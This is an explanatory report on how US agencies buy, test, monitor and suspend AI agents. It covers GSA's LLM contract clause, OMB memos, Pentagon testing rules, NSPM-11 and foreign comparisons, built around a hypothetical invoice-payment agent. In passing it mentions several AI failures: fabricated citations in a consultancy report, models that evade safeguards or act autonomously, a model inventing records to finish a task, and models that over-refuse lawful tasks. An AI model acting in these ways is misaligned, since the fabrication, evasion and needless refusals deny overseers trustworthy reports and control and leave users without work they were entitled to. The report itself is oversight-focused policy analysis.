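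These practices demand more of the agency than of the vendor. M-25-22 directs agencies to require enough information from vendors to complete the impact assessment. If the agency has no access to the source code, the model or its data, M-25-21 allows it to test the system by sending queries and observing the outputs. An agency can therefore meet the testing rule without inspecting the agent's internal workings.

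Appeals provide evidence that tests may miss, but mostly about errors that hurt the party appealing. If an agency judged its invoice agent by appeals, it would see most of the wrongful refusals but few of the wrongful payments, because suppliers have much less reason to complain about being paid twice than about being wrongly refused.

### The GSA clause and its drafts

GSA issued its clause, 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and its contracting officers have had to use it in new solicitations since 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, and formal rulemaking is still to come. GSA's procurement chief, Koses (2026), explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that officers may also add such changes to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something of value in return.

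According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for government-wide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts from which other agencies order. An agency that buys its invoice agent under its own contract would have to write similar terms itself.

The clause covers systems built on large language models (LLMs), which developers train mainly on text. According to Mondaq, it applies only when the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it. The invoice agent meets both conditions. The clause probably wouldn't cover the federal emergency agency's model for assessing damage from aerial images, because that model classifies images. FedScoop reports that the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, some of which M-25-22 would exclude as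 common commercial products.

GSA's first draft, the March *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much broader and applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It would also have required an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose and disclosure of how developers trained their models, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, replied that needless burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure.

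GSA published the June draft for comment in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft applied whenever an LLM would process government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to that trigger, and the Business Software Alliance (2026) criticised the draft's scope, its limits on open-source software and its treatment of intellectual property. The concern about scope was reasonable, because a caterer that used an LLM to sort its emails from an agency might have had to comply. The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

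The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts under which an LLM processes government data | LLM is a material feature, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Suppliers | Prime contractor answers for its AI suppliers | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
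| Foreign AI | Ban on components that non-US entities make or control | Ban removed | Contractor maximises use of US systems and discloses changes made for foreign governments |
| Suspension | Government may suspend use | Government may suspend use until the contractor fixes performance problems | Government may suspend use at any time |
| Cost of removing the system | No cap on the contractor's liability | Cap introduced | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

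Most of the revisions favour contractors, but the right to suspend became stronger. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes, including a narrower licence and risk-based screening for foreign ownership. It still asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden.

### What the clause lets an agency test and see

The government has the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The March draft had gone further, letting the government benchmark a system at any time without revealing its own methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

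This right helps the agency detect that a model has become less truthful. It is less helpful for deciding whether to accept an agent, because the agency assesses the LLM, not the whole agent. A model could answer 1,000 factual questions correctly and still search only the main warehouse when it runs inside the invoice agent. To find that fault, the agency has to run the whole agent on invoices whose delivery notes are at several sites. The contract should therefore combine GSA's assessment right with the access and time that M-25-22 requires.

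One of the listed factors is "unsolicited ideological content". Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from an executive order, but GSA removed the list of principles and most of the surrounding language. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could understand "ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the remaining language gave officials a little room to pressure vendors. The factor is also a poor acceptance criterion because it sets no limit or failure rate that a vendor could design for.

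The clause is more detailed about what the agency can see. The contractor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability in the use the agency has bought. If a system works through intermediate steps, such as searches or tool calls, the contractor must make a summary of the recorded steps available to users on screen (if the product has a user interface), to other software through a documented programming interface (API), and to administrators through an audit trail accessible by that API.

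Access through an API improves on the Horizon contract, which limited how many requests the Post Office could make for full branch records. The agency's own software could collect the record of every invoice each night. If officials noticed in March that a supplier had received two payments in January, they would already have both records.

However, the duty covers only the steps that the system records, so the agency will have little to read if the scaffold records few of them. The agency also does not own the audit trail. An agency can fix both problems with a contract that lists the events the scaffold must record, such as every search with its terms and results, and requires the contractor to keep those records for a set period or let the agency copy them.

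The contractor must also report some failures without being asked. According to Legal 500, it must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. The same deadline applies to an incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The contractor must then send daily updates until it has resolved the incident, and must preserve evidence for 90 days. The June draft covered a much wider range of incidents.

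These deadlines suit data breaches better than bad decisions. If the invoice agent reads every document correctly and leaves all the data intact, but pays a supplier for goods that never arrived, the contractor could argue that no reportable incident occurred. An agency that wants to hear about wrongful payments should define them as reportable.

### Stopping the agent

The June draft tied suspension to performance problems, and a contractor could have argued about whether it had solved them. The final clause drops that condition. Anex-Ries welcomed the firmer wording because AI tools often behave unexpectedly. An official who sees an agent make three strange payments in an hour can now stop it before investigating.

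The vendor has less freedom to stop performing than the buyer. GSA's general commercial terms, which Koses's memorandum reproduces, bar a vendor from suspending the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. If the vendor believes the agency has broken the contract, it must use the disputes process and keep performing. It also cannot reduce the level of service by rewriting its standard terms, because both sides must sign a contract modification to make that change.

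A right to suspend the agent is less useful if the agency cannot work without it. At 40,000 invoices a year, about 160 arrive each working day, so a two-week suspension leaves about 1,600 waiting. The Prompt Payment Act generally requires federal agencies to pay interest once a proper invoice is more than 30 days old. Without clerks who can take over, officials may hesitate to suspend the agent even when the contract clearly allows it.

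Leaving the vendor for good takes longer. Legal 500 explains that the contractor must support the export of government data in open or standard formats and avoid restrictions that would materially impair a move to another service. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and any model version it customised for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The agency should first copy whatever an auditor may need. M-25-22 asks agencies to plan for a change of vendor before they sign and to decide, where practicable, what would make them retire a system.

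### Who pays when the agent fails

If the government terminates the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor must pay the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If that costs $800,000 on a $2 million order, the contractor pays $500,000 and the agency pays the other $300,000. Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft introduced both the cap and a requirement to give the contractor written notice and a chance to correct the failure before termination.

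The cap applies to the cost of removing the system, not to money the agent has sent to the wrong account. To recover that money, the agency has to rely on its other contract terms. According to Mondaq, GSA's clause supplements the standard commercial terms in clause 52.212-4. Those terms have long excluded the contractor's liability for "consequential damages" from defects in accepted items, except where an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages are losses that a defect causes beyond the reduced value of the defective item.

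Suppose the agent pays $37,200 to a fraudster who has altered the bank details on an invoice. The agency could argue that it bought a service that sends money to the right account, so the loss is direct. The contractor would reply that it sold a software service, and that the stolen money is a consequence of a defect in that service. If the contractor won, the agency might recover part of its subscription fee but none of the $37,200.

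An express warranty would avoid the argument. For example, the vendor could promise to reimburse any payment that the agent sends to an account not in the supplier register. Vendors will charge for this promise or refuse to make it, but a vendor that can show such payments are rare should charge less. A narrow warranty is easier to price than a general promise that the agent will work properly, because both sides can estimate how often the failure occurs and how much each failure costs.

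GSA's general terms do protect agencies from having to cover the vendor's losses when a third party sues. Many commercial agreements require the customer to cover them, but in GSA contracts such a term is generally unenforceable against the government unless a statute authorises it, even if an employee has clicked "I agree".

### Suppliers that the agency never meets

The prime contractor is responsible for implementing GSA's clause, although another company usually supplies the model. The June draft was meant to bind everyone in the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's requirements would reach developers and others who might not be party to the prime contract.

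The idea worked especially badly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An integrator can build an invoice agent on such a model without dealing with the developer, so it has nobody to ask for a signature. PSC called these obligations unworkable. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data rather than depend on who made the model.

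GSA largely adopted that principle. The contractor must now pass requirements on to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the AI, to the extent that it handles government data. It must also use best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and can use their signed statements and existing security certificates as proof.

This rule is sensible for protecting data but less useful to an agency that wants to know how the agent will behave. A developer that never handles the agency's invoices has no duty under the clause to tell anyone about its model's weaknesses. If the integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the agency may have to find those weaknesses through its own tests.

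### European and Australian terms

The European Union relies more on legislation. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts its name on it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and assess conformity before sale. The deployer, such as a public agency that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

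These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying company invoices is not on the list, so even after 2027 most of a European agency's rights over its invoice agent would come from the contract.

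For those contracts, a group of procurement practitioners working with the European Commission published updated model clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Under the full version, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight. The supplier must also help the buyer explain individual decisions and cooperate with audits. The clauses deliberately leave out acceptance, payment, intellectual property and liability, so buyers attach them to a main contract.

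A European agency that used the model clauses would probably know more than an American one about how the supplier had built and checked its agent. It would still have to write its own acceptance test and decide who pays for a wrongful payment. The Act gives a buyer no general right to test a system before accepting it.

The Act helps more when the model developer holds the knowledge. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, with some exemptions for open-source models. An integrator in Europe therefore has a legal right to request this information, while an American one has to negotiate for it. The documentation may still omit the particular weakness that matters for invoices.

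Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers optional model clauses for government contracts. Some are for agencies that buy or commission an AI system, and cover areas such as testing, monitoring and transparency. Others are for sellers that use AI while providing some other service, and require the seller to get approval for its use of AI, keep records of it and remain responsible for the quality of the work. The American rules mostly leave this second situation to the individual contract.

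### Thirteen purchases before the new rules

There is little evidence yet on whether better contract terms lead to better purchases. The most detailed comes from GAO's April 2026 review, which studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth, involving 44 contracts and agreements. These cases can show how problems arise, but not how common they are across the government. M-25-22 had applied to new solicitations for only about six months when the review appeared, so most of these contracts probably predate it.

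Two of the cases suggest that a contractual right to test matters most when the buyer knows what to test for. Such a right would have helped the officials behind the targeting programme Maven only a little, because they had no agreed standard for judging the result. It would have helped the emergency agency's officials more, because they already knew the conditions in which their damage model was weak and could have written them into a test.

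M-25-22 addresses the Maven problem by encouraging agencies to state the outcomes they want and agree a plan for measuring them. It cannot supply the measures, and without universal AI tests, each agency has to work out what a good result is in its own field. An agency's payment officers already know what a good result is for invoices, but an agency buying an agent to summarise intelligence or draft policy advice would find it much harder to define one.

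### When the contractor is the one using AI

All these rights assume that the government knows it is buying AI. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the report in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

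A corrected version appeared in October 2025 and disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

The department could have caught the false citations by looking them up, as Rudge did. It is harder to check whether the analysis was sound, because a reader of the finished report cannot tell which parts came from a consultant's reasoning and which from a model. According to the corrected report, the tool ran under the department's licence and in its cloud account. The department therefore had some technical access to the tool, yet the version of the report it first published did not mention AI. If the report had been required to disclose the use of AI, the officials who received it would have known to check the references.

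American rules leave much the same gap. M-25-22 does not govern AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, although it directs agencies to consider whether a solicitation should require disclosure of such use. Unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise, GSA's clause excludes internal systems that the contractor neither delivers to the government nor lets it access. The exclusion is reasonable because most contractors now use AI somewhere, and reporting every use, including grammar checks, would create too much paperwork for the agency.

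But the exclusion depends on who operates the AI, even though the risk is often the same either way. Suppose the agency decides against buying an invoice agent and hires an accounting firm to check its invoices. The firm runs the same agent on its own computers and sends back a list of invoices to pay. The agent makes the same mistakes with public money, but the agency may have no audit trail and no right to assess or suspend the model. Legal 500 notes that other terms on protecting government information would still apply, but these would not help the agency detect a skipped search. The contracting officer can close most of this gap in the solicitation by requiring the firm to disclose any AI that decides which invoices to approve and by applying GSA's clause to that AI.

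## How do defence buyers test AI before fielding it?

A civil agency that buys an AI agent has to design most of its tests itself. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has professional testers and test ranges, and laws govern when its major weapons may enter full production. It has also had detailed rules for testing AI since 2024, but they do not cover generative AI, which includes the text-producing models inside agents.

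### Developmental and operational tests

The department tests most large systems in two ways. In developmental testing, the programme office, which manages the purchase, works with the contractor to check the design against its specification and find faults while they are cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system under realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy, to find out whether a unit equipped with it can do its job.

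Suppose a military finance office bought the invoice agent. Developmental testers would check that the agent reads scanned amounts correctly, finds the right contract and calls the payment tool with the right account number. Operational testers would give it to payment clerks at the end of the financial year, with a backlog, poor scans and a few forged invoices. They might find that the agent rejects the forged invoices but hurried clerks override it, a problem that testing the agent alone would not reveal.

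Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and a bad test result can delay or end their programme. Each US military service therefore has an operational test agency that does not report to the programme office. In 1983 Congress added a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. A major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on the results.

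The law also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct that test, except in roles they would fill in combat. If a vendor hosts an AI model, its engineers will also run the system in service, so they could reasonably claim this exception.

Operational tests can lead a buyer to cancel a weapon even after purchases have begun. In an early example, tests in 1985 found that the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun the US Army was already buying, improved little on existing air defences. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

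A system can meet its contract specification and still fail an operational test, and the buyer may then have to pay for something it does not want to field. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that programme offices agree on measures early with testers and operators and keep revising them, partly because a model's technical scores may not match how well the system performs in operation.

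### What the 2024 manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The programme prepares a test strategy long before any trial. If a system contains several models, the strategy must consider each one and their combined results. It must include model cards and data cards, which describe what each model can do and where its data came from. It must also cover the test measures, the use of simulation for rare or dangerous conditions, and the plan for monitoring the system in service. The amount of testing depends on the assessed risks to users and the mission.

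Testers also help shape the contract. The manual directs them to seek enough access to the developer's computing environment, training data, training methods and models, including the trained weights, to check the developer's performance results. But the manual binds only the department, and leading AI developers guard their weights and training data closely. OMB, by contrast, lets a civil agency test even a high-impact system without such access, by sending it queries and observing the outputs.

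The manual distinguishes four sets of data.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tracks learning and adjusts the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Assesses the trained model's capabilities and limitations | Yes, developer and testers share it |
| Independent test | Assesses performance in operational conditions | No |

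The last is a held-out test set, tasks that the buyer chooses and keeps from the supplier. It must not share any examples with the other three, and it must resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and contain examples unlike those in training. For the invoice agent, it might include invoices from a newly opened base, in a currency the developer never used. The programme must appoint a "trusted agent" (a person or body, not an AI agent) to help maintain the test data, and the held-out set should grow over time.

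Testers then need measures, and the manual names accuracy, precision and recall as basic ones for a model. These can give very different impressions of the same result. Suppose a drone's camera records 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks. The model labels 90 objects as tanks, 60 of them correctly.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all 10,000 objects that the model classifies correctly, here 99.3%.
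- **Precision** is the share of its "tank" labels that are right, 60 out of 90, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of the real tanks that it finds, 60 out of 100, or 60%.

If only 1% of the objects in a test are tanks, a model that never labels anything as a tank is still 99% accurate. A commander therefore needs to know both the model's precision and its recall, because low precision could lead to strikes on the wrong vehicles and low recall leaves enemy tanks undetected.

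Testers must also evaluate the whole system with its users. They measure how often it performs its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They assess whether users can predict its actions, even outside the conditions it was designed for, and can notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. In the finance office, testers could plant 20 wrong payments among 1,000 and count how many the clerks stop before the money is sent.

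During the test, the testers must automate what they can and document unexpected outcomes. When testing survivability, they must also attack the AI, for example by corrupting its training data or disguising its inputs. Because they cannot try every condition, the manual requires them to define the full range of conditions the system will operate in and set out their reasoning about how it will perform across that range. It also suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match real operations.

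The final reports cover operational effectiveness (whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system), suitability (whether the unit can use and maintain it) and, where they apply, survivability and lethality. The manual requires robust statistical analysis but sets no failure rate, sample size or confidence level. Each programme chooses its own, so two systems that testers judge "effective" may have met very different standards.

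### Systems that change after fielding

The manual requires testing to continue after the system enters service. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for triggering new tests, and the test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. The test plan must explain when and how often the developer retrains each model, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

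Testers also help monitor fielded systems. They must make it possible to quickly detect data drift, which occurs when the inputs in service move away from those the model learned from. The manual suggests automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system and the ability to go back to an earlier version. If a vendor hosts the invoice agent, the finance office can go back to last month's model only if the vendor has kept it available, so the contract would have to require that.

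One weakness of this scheme is that the programme manager writes the triggers. Every new test takes programme time and money, and a trigger such as "a significant change" lets the manager decide that an update was minor. A fixed trigger, such as any new model version or a fall of two percentage points in monthly accuracy, would be harder to avoid.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, adds stricter rules for weapons. The department issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last revised it in 2023. The directive requires realistic testing before fielding, and new testing if a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. Weapons must also let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

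### Generative AI and the 2025 guidebooks

The Department of Defense manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Until test procedures for them mature, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers typically use reinforcement learning to train the generative models inside agents, so the manual would exclude the invoice agent for both reasons.

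The caution is technically sound, because an agent is harder to score than an image classifier. A tester can label a photograph "tank" or "not a tank" and check the model's answer against the label. An agent may take 20 steps by any of several acceptable routes, and a harmless-looking search at step 5 may cause a wrong payment at step 18. But the exclusion leaves programme offices without specific operational-test rules for some of the systems they are now most eager to field. The offices can still follow the manual on held-out data, user trials and monitoring plans, all of which would suit an agent.

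In 2025, the Pentagon's developmental-test office published two non-binding guidebooks for the earlier stages of testing, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems. They treat testing as a continuous process that starts with the model alone, moves on to the complete system and its users, and continues after fielding. Testers can then build on evidence from one stage in the next.

The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends instruments that record what a system perceived and how it chose an action, so that a tester can distinguish a faulty sensor from a bad decision. The equivalent for the invoice agent is a log of every search and its results. The guidebook further recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler, well-tested component monitors a complex one and takes over if the complex one is about to cross a limit.

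These methods are useful only if testers know that a product contains AI. CNAS recommended that contracts require suppliers to identify which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns, so that testers do not discover "hidden AI" by accident.

### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published its own rules, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. JSP 936 covers the whole life of an AI system, from planning to use, and unlike the American manual, it does not exclude generative AI. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams assess a project's ethical risks early, and the more serious the risks, the more senior the person who must approve the project.

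Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E that must by law report to Parliament on major programmes. British defence relies more on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Unlike a test report, a safety case for the invoice agent would have to explain why good results on 500 test invoices should carry over to 40,000 real ones.

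The drawback is that the people who want the system often write the argument, so it needs a sceptical reader. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and both an independent adviser and the ministry's own team missed this.

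### The turn to speed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of deploying the latest leading models within 30 days of public release. It created a board that can waive internal rules, including those on testing, unless a statute requires them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the department's safeguards, notes that the strategy also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI and called for measures of how much new capabilities help the mission.

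The US Department of Defense agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025, then announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Buyers have good reason to field AI quickly. Suppose the finance office's current agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and a new version would get 1% wrong. At 40,000 invoices a year, each extra month of testing would result in about 33 avoidable errors. Delay matters more in war, where an enemy may already be using the newer technology. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and related software, had matched the targeting efficiency of an Iraq War operation with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000.

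Poor testing also causes some of the delay. GAO compared the department's test policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and gathering user feedback throughout. It found that the policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major programmes largely did not. Finding faults in one big test at the end delays a programme more than finding them along the way. CNAS adds that test safety rules could reflect the lower risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew.

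The argument is weaker when an error cannot be undone. A new model can also be better on average but worse in one important respect. If the new agent halved the overall error rate but began accepting forged bank details, the office could lose more money than before. So even a fast test should check forbidden actions separately.

How much a tester can do in 30 days depends largely on preparation. The agent can process thousands of invoices overnight. An office that already has 500 invoices with agreed answers could test a new model within a day or two, but if it has none, its payment officers need about 250 hours to prepare them first. Trials with real users take longer to arrange and are hard to shorten.

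At the end of the 30 days, an unprepared programme office will have little evidence except the vendor's benchmarks, the test scores that a developer publishes with a new model. The developer chooses which benchmarks to report and how to set up the model for them. A high score in mathematics or programming indicates general ability, but the finance office would learn very little from it about forged invoices.

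### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that AI systems have four qualities. For each quality, the table adds a check that testers could make on the invoice agent.

| Quality | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Possible check on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
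| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Share of ordinary invoices it decides correctly |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | Results on poor scans, new currencies and very long files |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Whether a new approval rule changes the right decisions and no others |
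| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it | Time from the first wrong payment until a clerk stops the agent |

These are useful headings for a test plan, but they have no failure rates or confidence levels. No finite test could confirm that a system literally works "without failure".

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on. This would help testers a great deal, because a test result applies to the version they tested. Civil agencies often have to rely on the vendor to tell them when the model has changed.

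The memorandum does not define a material modification, and agencies still need a way to detect one. If the department runs the model on its own isolated network, it can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with that of the tested version. If the vendor runs the model remotely, the department mostly has to trust the vendor or repeat the tests.

Two former officials assessed the memorandum, NSPM-11, for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, explained that the Biden administration had sent leading models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the policy and doubted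 that people would trust the administration to carry it out.

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the existing directive lacks specific test protocols for AI, so the update could significantly change how AI is tested. The defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems.

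By early December, neither the revised directive nor the test methods were public. The officials may still have met the October deadline, because the memorandum required them only to submit the methods to two White House advisers for review, at appropriate levels of classification. Contractors and programme offices without access to any drafts still had only the published rules from 2023 and 2024.

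### Who is left to test

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said that the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties did not shrink, so with half the staff it will probably have to rely more on results from programme offices and contractors, which Congress created it to check.

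The office that oversees responsible AI is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), citing GAO's October review, reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council for solving shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

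GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten cases cannot represent the 378 AI uses the department reported in February. But the three uncertain answers are a bad sign, because the manual requires a monitoring plan as part of the test strategy.

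Responsibility for testing autonomous weapons is also moving. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous warfare command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office that coordinates investment in unmanned systems would also handle developmental testing, and a task force that deploys autonomous systems would handle operational testing. This could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it would leave operational testing solely to people with a stake in fielding the system unless an independent tester reviews their results.

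### What the Maven figures show

Few results from military AI tests become public, but in 2024 Bloomberg reported some for the targeting programme Maven. Analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

The figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current performance. They are better evidence of why test conditions matter, since a test held only in a desert would not have revealed the problem with snow. A single percentage also doesn't show whether Maven mostly missed tanks or mostly misidentified other things as tanks.

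The figures also don't show that the corps should have gone without Maven. The software could search far more images than the analysts, and an analyst who checked its suggestions might have found more tanks in an hour than one working alone. To settle this, testers would have to compare analysts alone, the software alone and the two together on the same images.

### A shared test harness

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies in March 2026 for a system that could make such comparisons. The call, known as Mystic Depot, came jointly with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The two wanted a harness, a common piece of test equipment that can accept any contractor's AI and evaluate it in a consistent way. As Michael Peck reported for Military Times, it was to do the following:

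- test people alone, AI alone and the two together
- audit agents safely
- reproduce degraded networks and other operational stress in a controlled environment
- run automated attacks on the models
- explain what counts as a good score, in a form that decision-makers can use
- give no vendor or design a systematic advantage

A harness like this is probably the best way to meet the 30-day target while keeping testing independent. The finance office could plug in each new model on the day it is released and compare it with the old one on the same invoices, under the same attacks, without relying on the vendor's benchmarks. One team could maintain the software for many programmes, which matters when testers are scarce. In 2025, CNAS similarly called for common, validated simulation tools in place of separate ones for each programme.

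The harness would still need good test tasks, which only people who know the work can write. If every vendor competes on the same shared test, each will tune its models to score well on it, and the tasks will not stay secret for long once many models are tested on their vendors' servers. The manual's plan for an independent, growing dataset would help, provided someone has time to write the new tasks.

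### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop two limits in its Pentagon contract that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to deploy their AI on classified networks for lawful operational use. In October, Vincent described the dispute as ongoing.

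The episode shows that each side may be unable to check what it cares about most. A supplier that forbids a use can seldom see how the military uses its model on a classified network. It can try to train the model to refuse that use, but the model may also refuse lawful tasks that resemble it, and the buyer has to find out which tasks the model will refuse.

A contract that permits every lawful use does not guarantee that the model will carry out those uses, because the terms bind the company, while the model's behaviour comes from its training. A buyer that needs the model for a lawful mission should include realistic versions of that mission in the operational test and count the refusals. It should also test any uses that law, policy or contract prohibits, and count how often the model goes ahead.

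### A bill to make vendors report

The buyer's tests can't provide some evidence about a model because only the vendor has it. In autumn 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI contractors to share such evidence with the Pentagon. According to Vincent, the Act would apply to companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations.

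The companies would have to describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model.

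The reports on behaviour would probably be the most useful part for testers. If a developer disclosed that its model had sometimes invented records to finish a task, the finance office could write test invoices likely to make the agent invent a delivery note. But the seven-day period would begin only when the company discovered that a problem was material, which leaves the company much discretion. The threshold would also exclude most small integrators, even though they often build the scaffold and connect the payment tools.

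The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Such proposals are often added to the annual defence authorisation act. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that House and Senate staff were negotiating a compromise version of the act, which Congress might take up before the session ends. If neither the bill nor the act passes by then, work on the act will start again under Democratic committee leaders, and the senators will have to reintroduce their bill.
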